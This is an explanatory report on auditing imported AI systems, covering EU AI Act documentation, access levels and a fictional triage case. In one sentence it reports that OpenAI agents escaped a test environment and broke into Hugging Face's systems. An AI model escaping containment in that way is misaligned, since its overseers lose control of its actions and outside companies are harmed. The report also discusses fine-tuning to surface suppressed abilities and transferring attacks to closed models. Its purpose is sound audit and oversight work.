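# Auditing AI systems sold abroad: documentation, source-code access, explainability and the rights of the importing country

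## What it means to audit an AI system bought from another country

An AI system is software that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. Firms sell such systems across borders, and a hospital, bank or ministry may depend on one whose makers, records and computers are all abroad. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) puts the world market for AI sold as an online service at $40 billion in 2022 and calls the AI supply chain highly internationalised. Auditing an imported system means checking it against set criteria when most of the people who could answer questions about it work under another country's law.

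### The parties and the parts

An AI system's provider is the firm that develops it and places it on a market. The importing country is where people use the system, and the exporting country is where the provider is based.

In real purchases, these roles are harder to separate. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider. A health ministry that buys a foreign product under the foreign firm's brand is only a "deployer", a body that uses a system under its own authority. If the same ministry commissions the system and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider, even if nobody there has seen the code. The Act's term "importer" can also mislead, because it refers to a trader inside the Union that places on the market a system bearing a foreign firm's name, not to a country.

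Most AI systems contain at least one model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets these values, called weights, which determine how the model behaves when the code runs it. Source code is the human-readable text of the program. An inspector can read all of a firm's source code and learn little about how its model treats elderly patients, because that behaviour comes from the training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To reconstruct what happened on a particular day, the inspector needs the logs, which record the system's inputs and outputs.

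Providers usually treat much of this material as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights that a firm has posted for anyone to download are therefore not trade secrets, though the training data and methods behind them may still be.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and systems and advises on their risks. Britain's institute, set up in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. An institute of this kind is different from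 a regulator. In the EU, the national market surveillance authority can take measures against a product on the market.

### What counts as an audit

An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone independent of its provider. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) counts a company's internal teams as auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires only a "qualified party" in its general definition, but adds independence for the audits it proposes for the leading AI developers.

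An audit's criteria matter as much as the auditor's independence. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the American criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had marked as likely to reoffend, and argued that the rates put Black defendants at a disadvantage. The tool's developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in every racial group. A later check with an auditing tool confirmed both claims. If a ministry asks whether a hospital system is "fair" without choosing a measure, the answer will depend on the one the auditor uses.

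A provider's own testing is not an audit, even when the testing is good. The wording of the EU AI Act can obscure this. It defines "testing data" as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on sale, but the definition lets the provider's own staff do the evaluating. There is a fair case for relying on them, since they know the system best and, as Vadlamani and colleagues agree, internal teams have the deepest technical access. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. Developers cannot foresee every risk their systems pose in the outside world, and the people who judge whether a system is safe enough work for a firm that earns money by releasing it. Brundage and colleagues also cite some evidence that outside testing helps. The British institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then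 fixed them.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Either the provider or an accredited body carries it out, depending on the product and the law. It is self-testing with legal consequences when the provider does it, and an audit when an independent body does, though a narrow one because the law has already fixed the criteria. Certification follows, when the body issues a document stating that the product passed. A certificate rarely shows how close the product came to failing, or on whose patients the body tested it. Brundage and colleagues think an audit report should set out the auditor's reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

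Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because firms keep adjusting models and the software around them. The EU AI Act partly addresses this through the concept of a "substantial modification", which is a change not foreseen in the first conformity assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider planned for and described in that assessment falls outside the definition, however large it is.

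Incident investigation starts from a harm and works backwards to a cause. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An investigator might need to know what the system did to one patient on one night, which requires the logs from that night and the exact version then running, whereas an auditor wants to know how the system performs across all patients. Their findings can differ without contradiction, since a system can meet every audit criterion and still contribute to a death, or have no part in a death even though it would fail an audit. The two can also overlap, as Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a new audit.

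### Four ways a system crosses a border

An auditor's access to an AI system depends first on how it was delivered. The table shows the usual access for each form of delivery, though a contract can change it.

| Form of delivery | Who holds the code | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | Who can change the system after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service reached over the internet | Provider | Provider | Provider; the buyer has only what it recorded itself | Provider, at any time |
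| Software installed on the buyer's machines | Provider has the source code; buyer has a compiled copy | Buyer has a file, sometimes encrypted | Buyer, unless the software sends records back | Provider, through updates that the buyer can often delay |
| Component inside a product | Component's maker, sometimes also the product's manufacturer | Stored in the device, or on the maker's servers | The device or the manufacturer's servers | Manufacturer, through device updates |
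| Downloadable weights | Code for running the model is usually public; training code often is not | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

The buyer of an online AI service owns almost nothing that an auditor could examine. The provider can replace the model overnight and decides how long records are kept. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the American company requires 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. An investigator who arrives after that period may have only the customer's own records to examine.

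When software is installed at the hospital, the hospital can freeze a version so that an auditor has something stable to test. It can run a thousand old cases through that version and run them again next month. But having the program does not mean the auditor can understand how it works, because a compiled program consists of machine instructions, which are far harder to follow than the source code they came from.

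Components are the easiest form to overlook. A hospital that buys a bedside monitor may not know that the alarm relies on a model from another firm in another country. The EU AI Act calls a firm that builds a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider", whether or not the model is the firm's own. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a failure can come from the way the parts fit together as well as from the model, which a test of a single part can miss.

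An institute can test an open-weight model without the provider's help, because anyone can download the model's weights. The AI Security Institute tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their skill at cyberattack and defence tasks was close to that of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But once thousands of people hold copies of a model, the provider cannot withdraw a faulty version, and any of those people may have altered theirs. Hosting firms also commonly run open-weight models and sell access to them over the internet. An auditor can then download what is supposedly the same model, but still has to find out whether the host is running it unaltered.

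### Why distance makes the work harder

A government can send inspectors to a domestic firm to question the engineers and copy the files. A foreign provider's engineers and files are outside the government's jurisdiction, so what officials can obtain depends on local law, the purchase contract and the provider's goodwill. The EU AI Act provides for an "authorised representative", someone inside the Union who accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This gives the authorities a local contact, but the engineers remain abroad.

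Developers' willingness to cooperate with auditors has understandable limits. Jones and colleagues report that developers fear losing trade secrets and having their reputation damaged by a bad result. The first fear has some precedent, since certain governments have made foreign firms disclose proprietary information as a condition of doing business, in order to acquire their technology. As a result, according to Jones and colleagues, developers often decide what outsiders may examine, and auditors fall back on black-box testing, in which they can only send inputs and see outputs.

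Even when a provider tests carefully and reports honestly, its results may not carry over to the importing country, because providers tend to test on data from their home market and earlier customers. Vadlamani and colleagues note that evaluators commonly overlook how developers collected the training data and whether it represents different social and cultural groups. They add that performance can degrade when the cases a system handles differ from its training data. A medical system trained where malaria is rare may misread a fever where malaria is common, and may not recognise a regional word for chest pain. The importing country is better placed to test for such errors because it has the patients, the records and the people who speak the language.

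The exporting country's government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. Also in June, the administration asked another American developer, OpenAI, to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

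Auditors felt the effect in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. By then, Anthropic had already failed to supply its Mythos 5.1 model. An official said the United States wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. A government has grounds for wanting to test a new model first if the model might help someone attack its networks. The administration then dropped the request, according to a newspaper report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is a nuisance for a research institute, but a hospital that had built its admissions around Fable 5 would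 have lost the model for nearly three weeks in June, with no warning.

### A fictional case: triage in Arvenia

This example is invented, including the countries and companies. The health ministry of Arvenia buys a triage system called Sorrel for its public emergency departments. The provider, Tessel Health, is based in Belmark. When a patient arrives, a nurse types a few sentences about the complaint and enters the pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level. Tessel's own code, installed on the hospital's machines, removes the patient's name and sends the nurse's sentences over the internet to a general-purpose model, which another company, Orrin, runs in a third country, Corland. The model returns a list of symptoms and how severe each one is. Tessel's code combines the list with the measurements and assigns an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). The nurse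 can overrule it.

Sorrel therefore crosses the border both as installed software and as an online service, and it has two exporting countries. The ministry has a contract with Tessel but not with Orrin. In the EU, Sorrel would be a high-risk system because the EU AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as high-risk. The duties for such systems are not yet in force. Validaitor, a compliance vendor, says they start on 2 December 2027.

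Arvenia's AI safety institute has the job of telling the ministry whether Sorrel is safe to use. It would want to know:

- Of the patients who turned out to need immediate care, what share did Sorrel place at level 3 or below, and does that share differ by age, sex, region or first language?
- On whose patients, and in which language, did Tessel test the system?
- When Sorrel gets a level wrong, does the error come from Orrin's model misreading the nurse's sentences, or from Tessel's code weighing the symptoms badly?
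- What can Sorrel show a doctor who asks why a patient got a 4?
- Which version of the model is answering today, and will anyone tell the hospitals before Orrin replaces it?
- What happens in the waiting room if the connection to Corland fails, or if Corland's government orders Orrin to stop serving foreigners?
- How much of the nurses' text does Orrin keep, for how long, and could an Arvenian investigator obtain it after a death?
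- How often do nurses overrule Sorrel, and how often are they right?
- Have hospitals in other countries reported harm, and would Tessel have to pass those reports on?

The institute can answer the first of these questions largely by itself, by running Sorrel on past cases whose outcomes the hospitals already know. Tessel can answer several more if it chooses to or the contract requires it. The questions about the model have to go to Orrin, which has sold the ministry nothing and has no obligation to answer. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. By that standard, reading all of Tessel's code would give the institute only part of an audit.

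## Technical documentation: what the provider must write down and hand over

Tessel Health knows whose patients it tested Sorrel on and has probably written it down. If it sold Sorrel in the EU, it would have to include this in the technical documentation, the file in which a provider describes how it built and tested a system and how it intends people to use it. Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write this file before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, with enough information for national authorities and "notified bodies", the accredited organisations that carry out conformity assessments, to judge this for themselves.

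A hospital gets only the instructions for use, which explain how to operate the system and what its limits are. The technical file has to include these instructions, but they are a small part of it. A ministry that wants the rest needs either a law that entitles its authorities to the file or a clause in the purchase contract.

AI developers also publish documents that look similar. A model card is a short description of a model, usually with its intended uses, test scores and known weaknesses. A system card is a longer report that also covers the safeguards around the model, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release one with a new model. Both can be very informative, but the developer writes them for the public and largely decides what goes in, so Orrin could publish a two-hundred-page system card that doesn't mention emergency medicine.

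A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. It is used mainly for security, so that when someone finds a flaw in a common component, the hospital can check whether it has that component. The AI Act does not require such a list, but the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, will from December 2027. An accurate bill of materials for Sorrel could still omit the most important part, Orrin's model, because these lists usually cover the installed program and the model runs on Orrin's own computers in Corland.

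### The nine points of Annex IV

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider writes all of it about its own product, so the table separates what an outsider can check by reading the documentation from what requires access to the system, or to the records and people behind it. This distinction is not in the Act, and some of the placements are debatable.

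| Point | What the provider writes | What a reader can check on paper | What takes more than paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface, forms of delivery, instructions for use | Whether the instructions fit the stated purpose | Whether the hospital is running that version |
| 2. Development | Methods, third-party models, design choices, architecture, origin of the data, test reports, cybersecurity | Who the test patients were; whether the reports have dates and signatures | Whether the tests give the same results again; whether the data match the description |
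| 3. Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable risks, human oversight, input data | Which groups have no figure | Whether the figures are right |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | Nearly everything | Little |
| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds and reduces risks | Whether an obvious risk is missing | Whether staff follow the procedure |
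| 6. Changes | Relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life | Gaps between one version and the next | Changes that nobody recorded |
| 7. Standards | Official standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Whether the standards cover this kind of system | Whether the system meets them |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the declaration | Whether it exists and names this system | Whether it is true |
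| 9. Monitoring after sale | The plan for tracking performance in use | Whether the plan would catch likely failures | What the monitoring has found |

An auditor can learn more from the documents alone, without access to the software, than the third column might suggest. Suppose Tessel's file reports that Sorrel gave 98% of patients the right urgency level in tests on 60,000 hospital visits in Belmark. Arvenia's institute can see that nobody tested the system on Arvenian patients or on notes in their language. It can also object to the measure, because if 2% of the patients in Belmark needed immediate care, Sorrel could have missed every one of them and still scored 98%.

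The institute does need access to find out whether the 98% is accurate. The file helps with this too, because it gives the institute a definite figure to test. If Tessel reports that Sorrel placed 3% of the most urgent patients too low and the institute finds 9%, Tessel has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as a different mix of patients or a later version. But Annex IV requires the people responsible to date and sign the test reports, and EU authorities can fine a provider for giving them false information, so inventing the 3% would be risky.

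Point 6 covers changes "made by the provider", and this wording is a weakness that matters for Sorrel. If Orrin replaces its model overnight, Orrin has made the change, and Tessel can update its own file only if it finds out.

### When the duties start

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as Sorrel would be, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The regulation did not change Annex IV.

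The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. Tessel could sell one copy of Sorrel to a private clinic in the EU in November 2027 and go on selling the same design to other private clinics for years without an Annex IV file. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. An importing country that copies the EU's rules might want to consider carefully whether to include this exemption, because it spares providers from documenting old products from scratch but covers products already being used to treat patients.

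The duties for general-purpose models started earlier, on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. These are models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into their own products.

### Two files for one model

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the authorities and follows Annex XI. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the developer obtained and filtered the training data, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. Article 53 also requires this set to include the results of the model's evaluation. If the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, the developer must also describe in detail how it evaluated the model and any adversarial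 testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The developer does not have to send this file to anyone until asked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI regulator, can request it, and a national authority that needs information for its supervisory work can have the AI Office ask on its behalf.

The other set of documents is for firms that build the model into their products, and Annex XII requires less in it. At a minimum, it must cover the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer permits, the maximum input length, and the type and origin of the training data. It need not cover computing power, energy, the reasoning behind the design or evaluation results. A firm in Tessel's position could still ask for the evaluation results, because Article 53 also requires the documents to give it "a good understanding of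 the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The same provision protects the developer's trade secrets, so the two sides could easily disagree about what a good understanding requires.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily and use as evidence of compliance, has a chapter on both sets of documentation. It says signatories may have to adapt what they provide as technology and markets change, so that downstream firms can still use it.

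A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption does not apply if the licence restricts what people may do with the model, even if anyone can download the weights. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. An institute can therefore have all of a model's weights on its own machines but no right to an account of how the developer tested it.

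### When the seller does not have the documents

Tessel has to describe Sorrel's development, including any model it took from another firm, but Orrin has most of the facts about the model. Article 25 therefore requires the two firms to make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help Tessel needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, described the change as extending the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models.

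For Sorrel, Tessel could use the agreement to ask for what Annex XII leaves out: notice before Orrin replaces the model, error rates on short clinical notes, and a frozen version to test against. It might not get them, since it may be one of many thousands of customers who accepted Orrin's standard terms on a web page. The Act does not list what the agreement must contain, and any model contract terms the AI Office writes will be voluntary. The threat of a fine does give Orrin a reason to reply to Tessel's requests.

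The position changes if there is no Tessel and a hospital itself starts using Orrin's general-purpose chatbot to triage patients. The hospital becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Orrin then has to give the hospital adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system, unless Orrin has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough. This exception seems fair to a developer who never wanted its chatbot used for triage, but it leaves the hospital legally responsible for a system it cannot document.

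Real supply chains can be more complicated than either example. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that they are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's defined roles suggest. Orrin might have started from someone else's open-weight model, or might rent its computers from a fourth company, and each extra firm means another agreement to negotiate.

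Arvenia is not in the EU, so no one owes it any of these duties. But if Tessel and Orrin also sell in the EU, much of the paperwork will exist anyway, and the ministry can make a copy of Tessel's file a condition of purchase. It can also require Tessel to obtain from Orrin whatever Tessel would need under Article 25. Setting these conditions is probably the cheapest improvement a small importing country can make.

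### Ten years, and someone to ask

A provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 18 also covers the records of its quality management system, its declaration of conformity and any approvals and decisions from notified bodies. The ten years run from the sale, so if a hospital uses a system for twelve years, the provider could be free to discard the documentation during the last two. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so they may be gone long before the documentation is.

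A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative before it sells in the EU. Recital 82 explains that this ensures someone there can always give the authorities the information they need. Under Article 22, the representative of a high-risk provider checks that the documentation and the conformity assessment exist, keeps a copy of the file for ten years, and hands over information when an authority makes a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the authorities why. Article 54 requires a similar representative for developers of general-purpose models. This representative keeps the Annex XI file, and the same open-source exemption applies.

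This helps an inspector, because the file is within a local court's jurisdiction even if the provider stops answering letters or goes bankrupt. But the representative does not have to check that the file is accurate, and can supply only the logs that the provider controls. In Sorrel's case, Tessel's representative could give access to Tessel's logs, but not to whatever Orrin recorded in Corland. If the representative resigns, the authorities learn that something is wrong but lose their local contact just when they are likely to have questions.

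South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a comparable duty. A foreign AI company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic agent, but only if its revenue or number of users passes a threshold that the government sets by decree. The agent reports on safety measures for the largest models, can ask the science ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps the company meet the duties that follow if it does. If the agent breaks the Act while doing this work, the law treats the company as the offender. The threshold spares small exporters an expense, but it depends on the size of the firm rather than the danger of the product, and a specialist like Tessel could easily fall below it. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won (about $20,000), a small amount for a company above the threshold.

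Britain has no general AI law, but a foreign manufacturer that sells medical devices there must appoint a "UK Responsible Person", who keeps the technical file available to the regulator. That rule would apply to Sorrel if it counted as a medical device, regardless of Tessel's size.

### How much developers publish

The files that regulators receive are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality. Developers' public disclosures are easier to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an academic project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers defined 100 indicators, covering matters such as the data, labour and computing power used to build a model. They then gathered public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest the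 scores before publication. For the second, in May 2024, fourteen companies wrote reports about themselves, disclosing information they had not published before.

The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies for 2025, so the fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

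The Index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by publishing an unflattering fact. A developer with a low score, such as 14 points, might still have an excellent unpublished Annex XI file ready for the AI Office to request. A country outside the EU therefore has reason to put documentation duties into its own law or contracts rather than rely on what companies choose to publish.

### The cost to small exporters

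Small exporters reasonably complain that much of the cost of a technical file is fixed, so a firm selling to three hospitals has to cover the same nine points as one selling to three thousand. If every importing country wants its own format, language and representative, the small firm pays again for each country. EU lawmakers conceded part of the point in the Omnibus, which describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they did far too little about it. In Raposo's view, the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. Arvenia should worry too, because if paperwork drives away small providers, its hospitals will be left with a few very large ones, which have less reason to answer a small country's questions.

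The EU's answer is to let small and medium-sized firms, and those that have just outgrown that category, cover Annex IV in a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies must accept. How much information auditors lose will depend on the form. A shorter description of the hardware would do no harm, but replacing the results for each group of patients with a single accuracy figure would remove some of the most useful information in the file.

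The complaint is only partly justified, because most of what Annex IV requires is information that a firm selling a triage system ought to have anyway, such as whom it tested the system on and how often it was wrong. If Tessel cannot afford to find that out, it should not be selling Sorrel to emergency departments. Duplicated paperwork is harder to defend, but an importing country can avoid much of it by accepting the EU file unchanged and asking only for a supplement on its own patients. Arvenia would still have to pay for some local testing, or make Tessel pay.

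## Source code, weights and data: what an auditor can learn from each

Before Arvenia's institute tests anything, it has to decide which parts of Sorrel to ask for. A request for "access to the software" is too vague, because different firms hold different parts, and a part the institute can use to answer one question is often no help with another. For example, the institute could run 50,000 old cases through Sorrel without noticing that the program sends a copy of each record to a server in Belmark.

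### The parts of a system

| Part | What it is | What an auditor can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that set the model's weights | The learning method, the goal of the training, which records the firm dropped beforehand | How the finished model behaves |
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished model and handles its inputs and outputs | Where data goes, fixed rules, security flaws | What the model will answer |
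| Weights | The numbers the model learned | How a frozen copy behaves, and what happens inside it as it works | Why training produced these numbers |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Which patients are missing or mislabelled | What the model took from the examples |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that reach the model before each user's input | What the firm told the model to do | Whether the model does it |
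| Filters | Separate programs or models that block or change inputs and outputs | What the system refuses to pass on | What the model would do without them |
| Logs | Records of inputs, outputs and errors | What happened in real use | Anything the program did not record |

In a contract or a statute, "source code" can mean the training code, the inference code or both. An auditor needs the inference code to find out where a patient's notes go, and the training code, which never leaves Corland, to find out how Orrin cleaned its data. Whether a treaty that protects source code also protects weights is a separate question for trade lawyers.

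The system prompt is easy to forget because it is neither code nor weights. Tessel's might be a page of plain-language instructions for Orrin's model to list symptoms in a fixed format. If someone at Tessel added "when in doubt, choose the milder description", Sorrel could become more dangerous in an afternoon with no change to its code or Orrin's weights. An importing country that lists the parts it may inspect should include the system prompt.

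Filters can also mislead an auditor. Suppose Orrin blocks text about self-harm, and the filter deletes a nurse's sentence about an overdose before the model receives it. To the hospital, Sorrel would seem bad at recognising overdoses, although the model might handle them well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot study its filters separately from its other parts. The auditor might then recommend retraining the model, which would not help because the filter would still delete the sentence.

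Training data can show an auditor problems that the developer overlooked. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. For Sorrel, the useful discoveries would be more ordinary. An auditor might find that the data contains almost no examples of malaria, or that some of the test cases were also in the training set, which would inflate the test scores.

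Logs are less reliable evidence than they look, because they are ordinary files. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warn that anyone with the right permissions can rewrite a log until it has nothing to do with what the program did. Operators who need reliable logs therefore often send them straight to a separate machine that few people can alter. Arvenia could ask for the logs to be sent to such a machine in its own ministry.

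### Why code explains a program but not a model

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. They were responding to a common view among legal scholars that disclosing software is the way to make it accountable.

Suppose Tessel's programmers wrote Sorrel's last step by hand, and one line assigns level 1 to any patient with an oxygen level below 90%. A reviewer who finds that line, and checks that no other line overrides it, knows that Sorrel will assign level 1 to every such patient, including patients unlike anyone in the tests.

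Orrin's inference code contains no comparable line about chest pain. It turns the nurse's words into numbers, combines them with billions of weights, and turns the result back into words. The same code could run a model that recognises nearly every heart attack or one that recognises none, depending on the weights. Kroll and colleagues likewise point out that, in machine learning generally, a reviewer of the code sees the method of learning, but the rule that decides cases comes from the data.

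An auditor with both the training code and the data can learn somewhat more, since in principle someone could repeat the training and compare the results. But this would be very expensive for a large model, and training usually involves random choices, so even a faithful repeat can produce different weights.

Even for ordinary programs, Kroll and colleagues think people expect too much from reading code. Their main example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming mistake, passed an open-source review, and remained for two years in code anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding such mistakes also missed it. Kroll and colleagues also mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write malicious code that looks harmless to other programmers.

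There is also a mathematical limit, because a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. People can still prove useful things about particular programs, but this is much easier if the programmers planned for the proof from the start, as some do in aviation. By the time a ministry buys a finished product, it is mostly too late for such planning.

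### What a code review still finds

Tessel's code is still useful to an auditor. According to Kroll and colleagues, reading a program can establish what data it takes in, what kinds of output it can produce, and which inputs get special treatment.

Tracing where data goes is probably the best reason to ask for the source code. Sorrel is supposed to remove the patient's name before sending the nurse's sentences to Corland. Test cases will show what urgency level comes back, but not whether the date of birth and postcode went out with the text. With the code, a reviewer can follow each field from the nurse's form to the line that sends it. Monitoring the hospital's network would help too, but if the traffic is encrypted, it may show only that some data was sent.

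Next, an auditor can look for fixed rules in the code. For example, a programmer may have added an exception for people with a certain diagnosis after one hospital in Belmark complained about too many level 1 patients. Testers would need some luck to trigger that exception, but someone reading the code can search for every place where the program branches. Reading the code also reduces the number of tests needed. If the program treats all temperatures above 41°C alike, one test can cover them all, as Kroll and colleagues explain.

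Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that officials approved based on the manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug let it give unsafe doses, and there were six accidents and three deaths. A good review might have found the bug, but reviewers can miss serious errors, as they did with Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for about two years in publicly available code.

A reviewer can also compare the code with the technical documentation. Tessel's file might state that Sorrel shows an error message when the connection to Corland fails, while the code assigns level 4 without showing an error. The institute could discover this by unplugging a cable, but only if someone thought to try it. Reading the code helps reviewers identify which failures to test.

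The review has to cover the installed versions. Most programs rely on other people's code, and changing the version of a single component can greatly change what the same line does. The institute must also make sure the hospitals run the code it reviewed, which can take more effort than the review.

Some causes of unfairness lie outside the code, weights and data. Replying to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from broader social processes, so careful technical design cannot guarantee its absence. If nurses in Belmark have for years taken migrants' pain less seriously, any model trained on their records will reproduce that judgement. This could happen even with perfect code, so Arvenia would have to look at what happens to patients.

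### Levels of access

Auditors classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets the auditor only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. Casper and colleagues also count fine-tuning as part of white-box access. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, and it can bring out abilities that the developer had tried to suppress.

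The term "white-box" has an older meaning that can cause trouble in contracts. Software engineers use "white-box testing" for tests designed with knowledge of a program's internal structure, usually its source code. A provider could therefore honestly promise white-box access, hand over the inference code and withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues put source code, documentation, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

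Records and staff belong in that separate category too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading developers to see governance records and how each company divides its computing power, and to interview employees. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down. For example, a Tessel engineer may remember that the team tried Sorrel on notes in a second language, got poor results and dropped the idea.

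Time matters as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as a separate dimension beside access to the model and information about it. They report that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that is, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

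- black-box access with minimal information, which might do for a minor update;
- grey-box access with substantial information, for a large jump in capability;
- white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result.

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. Although they worked on site, they lacked black-box access to the main model involved, meaning they could not query it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

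According to Vadlamani and colleagues, regulators typically get grey-box or white-box access, while outside researchers get black-box access. Arvenia's institute is a government body, but without legal power over Tessel or Orrin it will probably get only black-box access.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and observe outputs. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and their results depend heavily on which ones they choose. A developer that knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without removing the underlying fault. Black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that a system has none.

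Access to the weights lets an auditor calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and so search for failures systematically. Researchers have developed attacks on open-weight models and found that some of them also worked on closed models such as GPT-4. As a partial substitute for access to the weights, the institute could search an open-weight model for inputs that cause failures, then try those inputs on Orrin's model.

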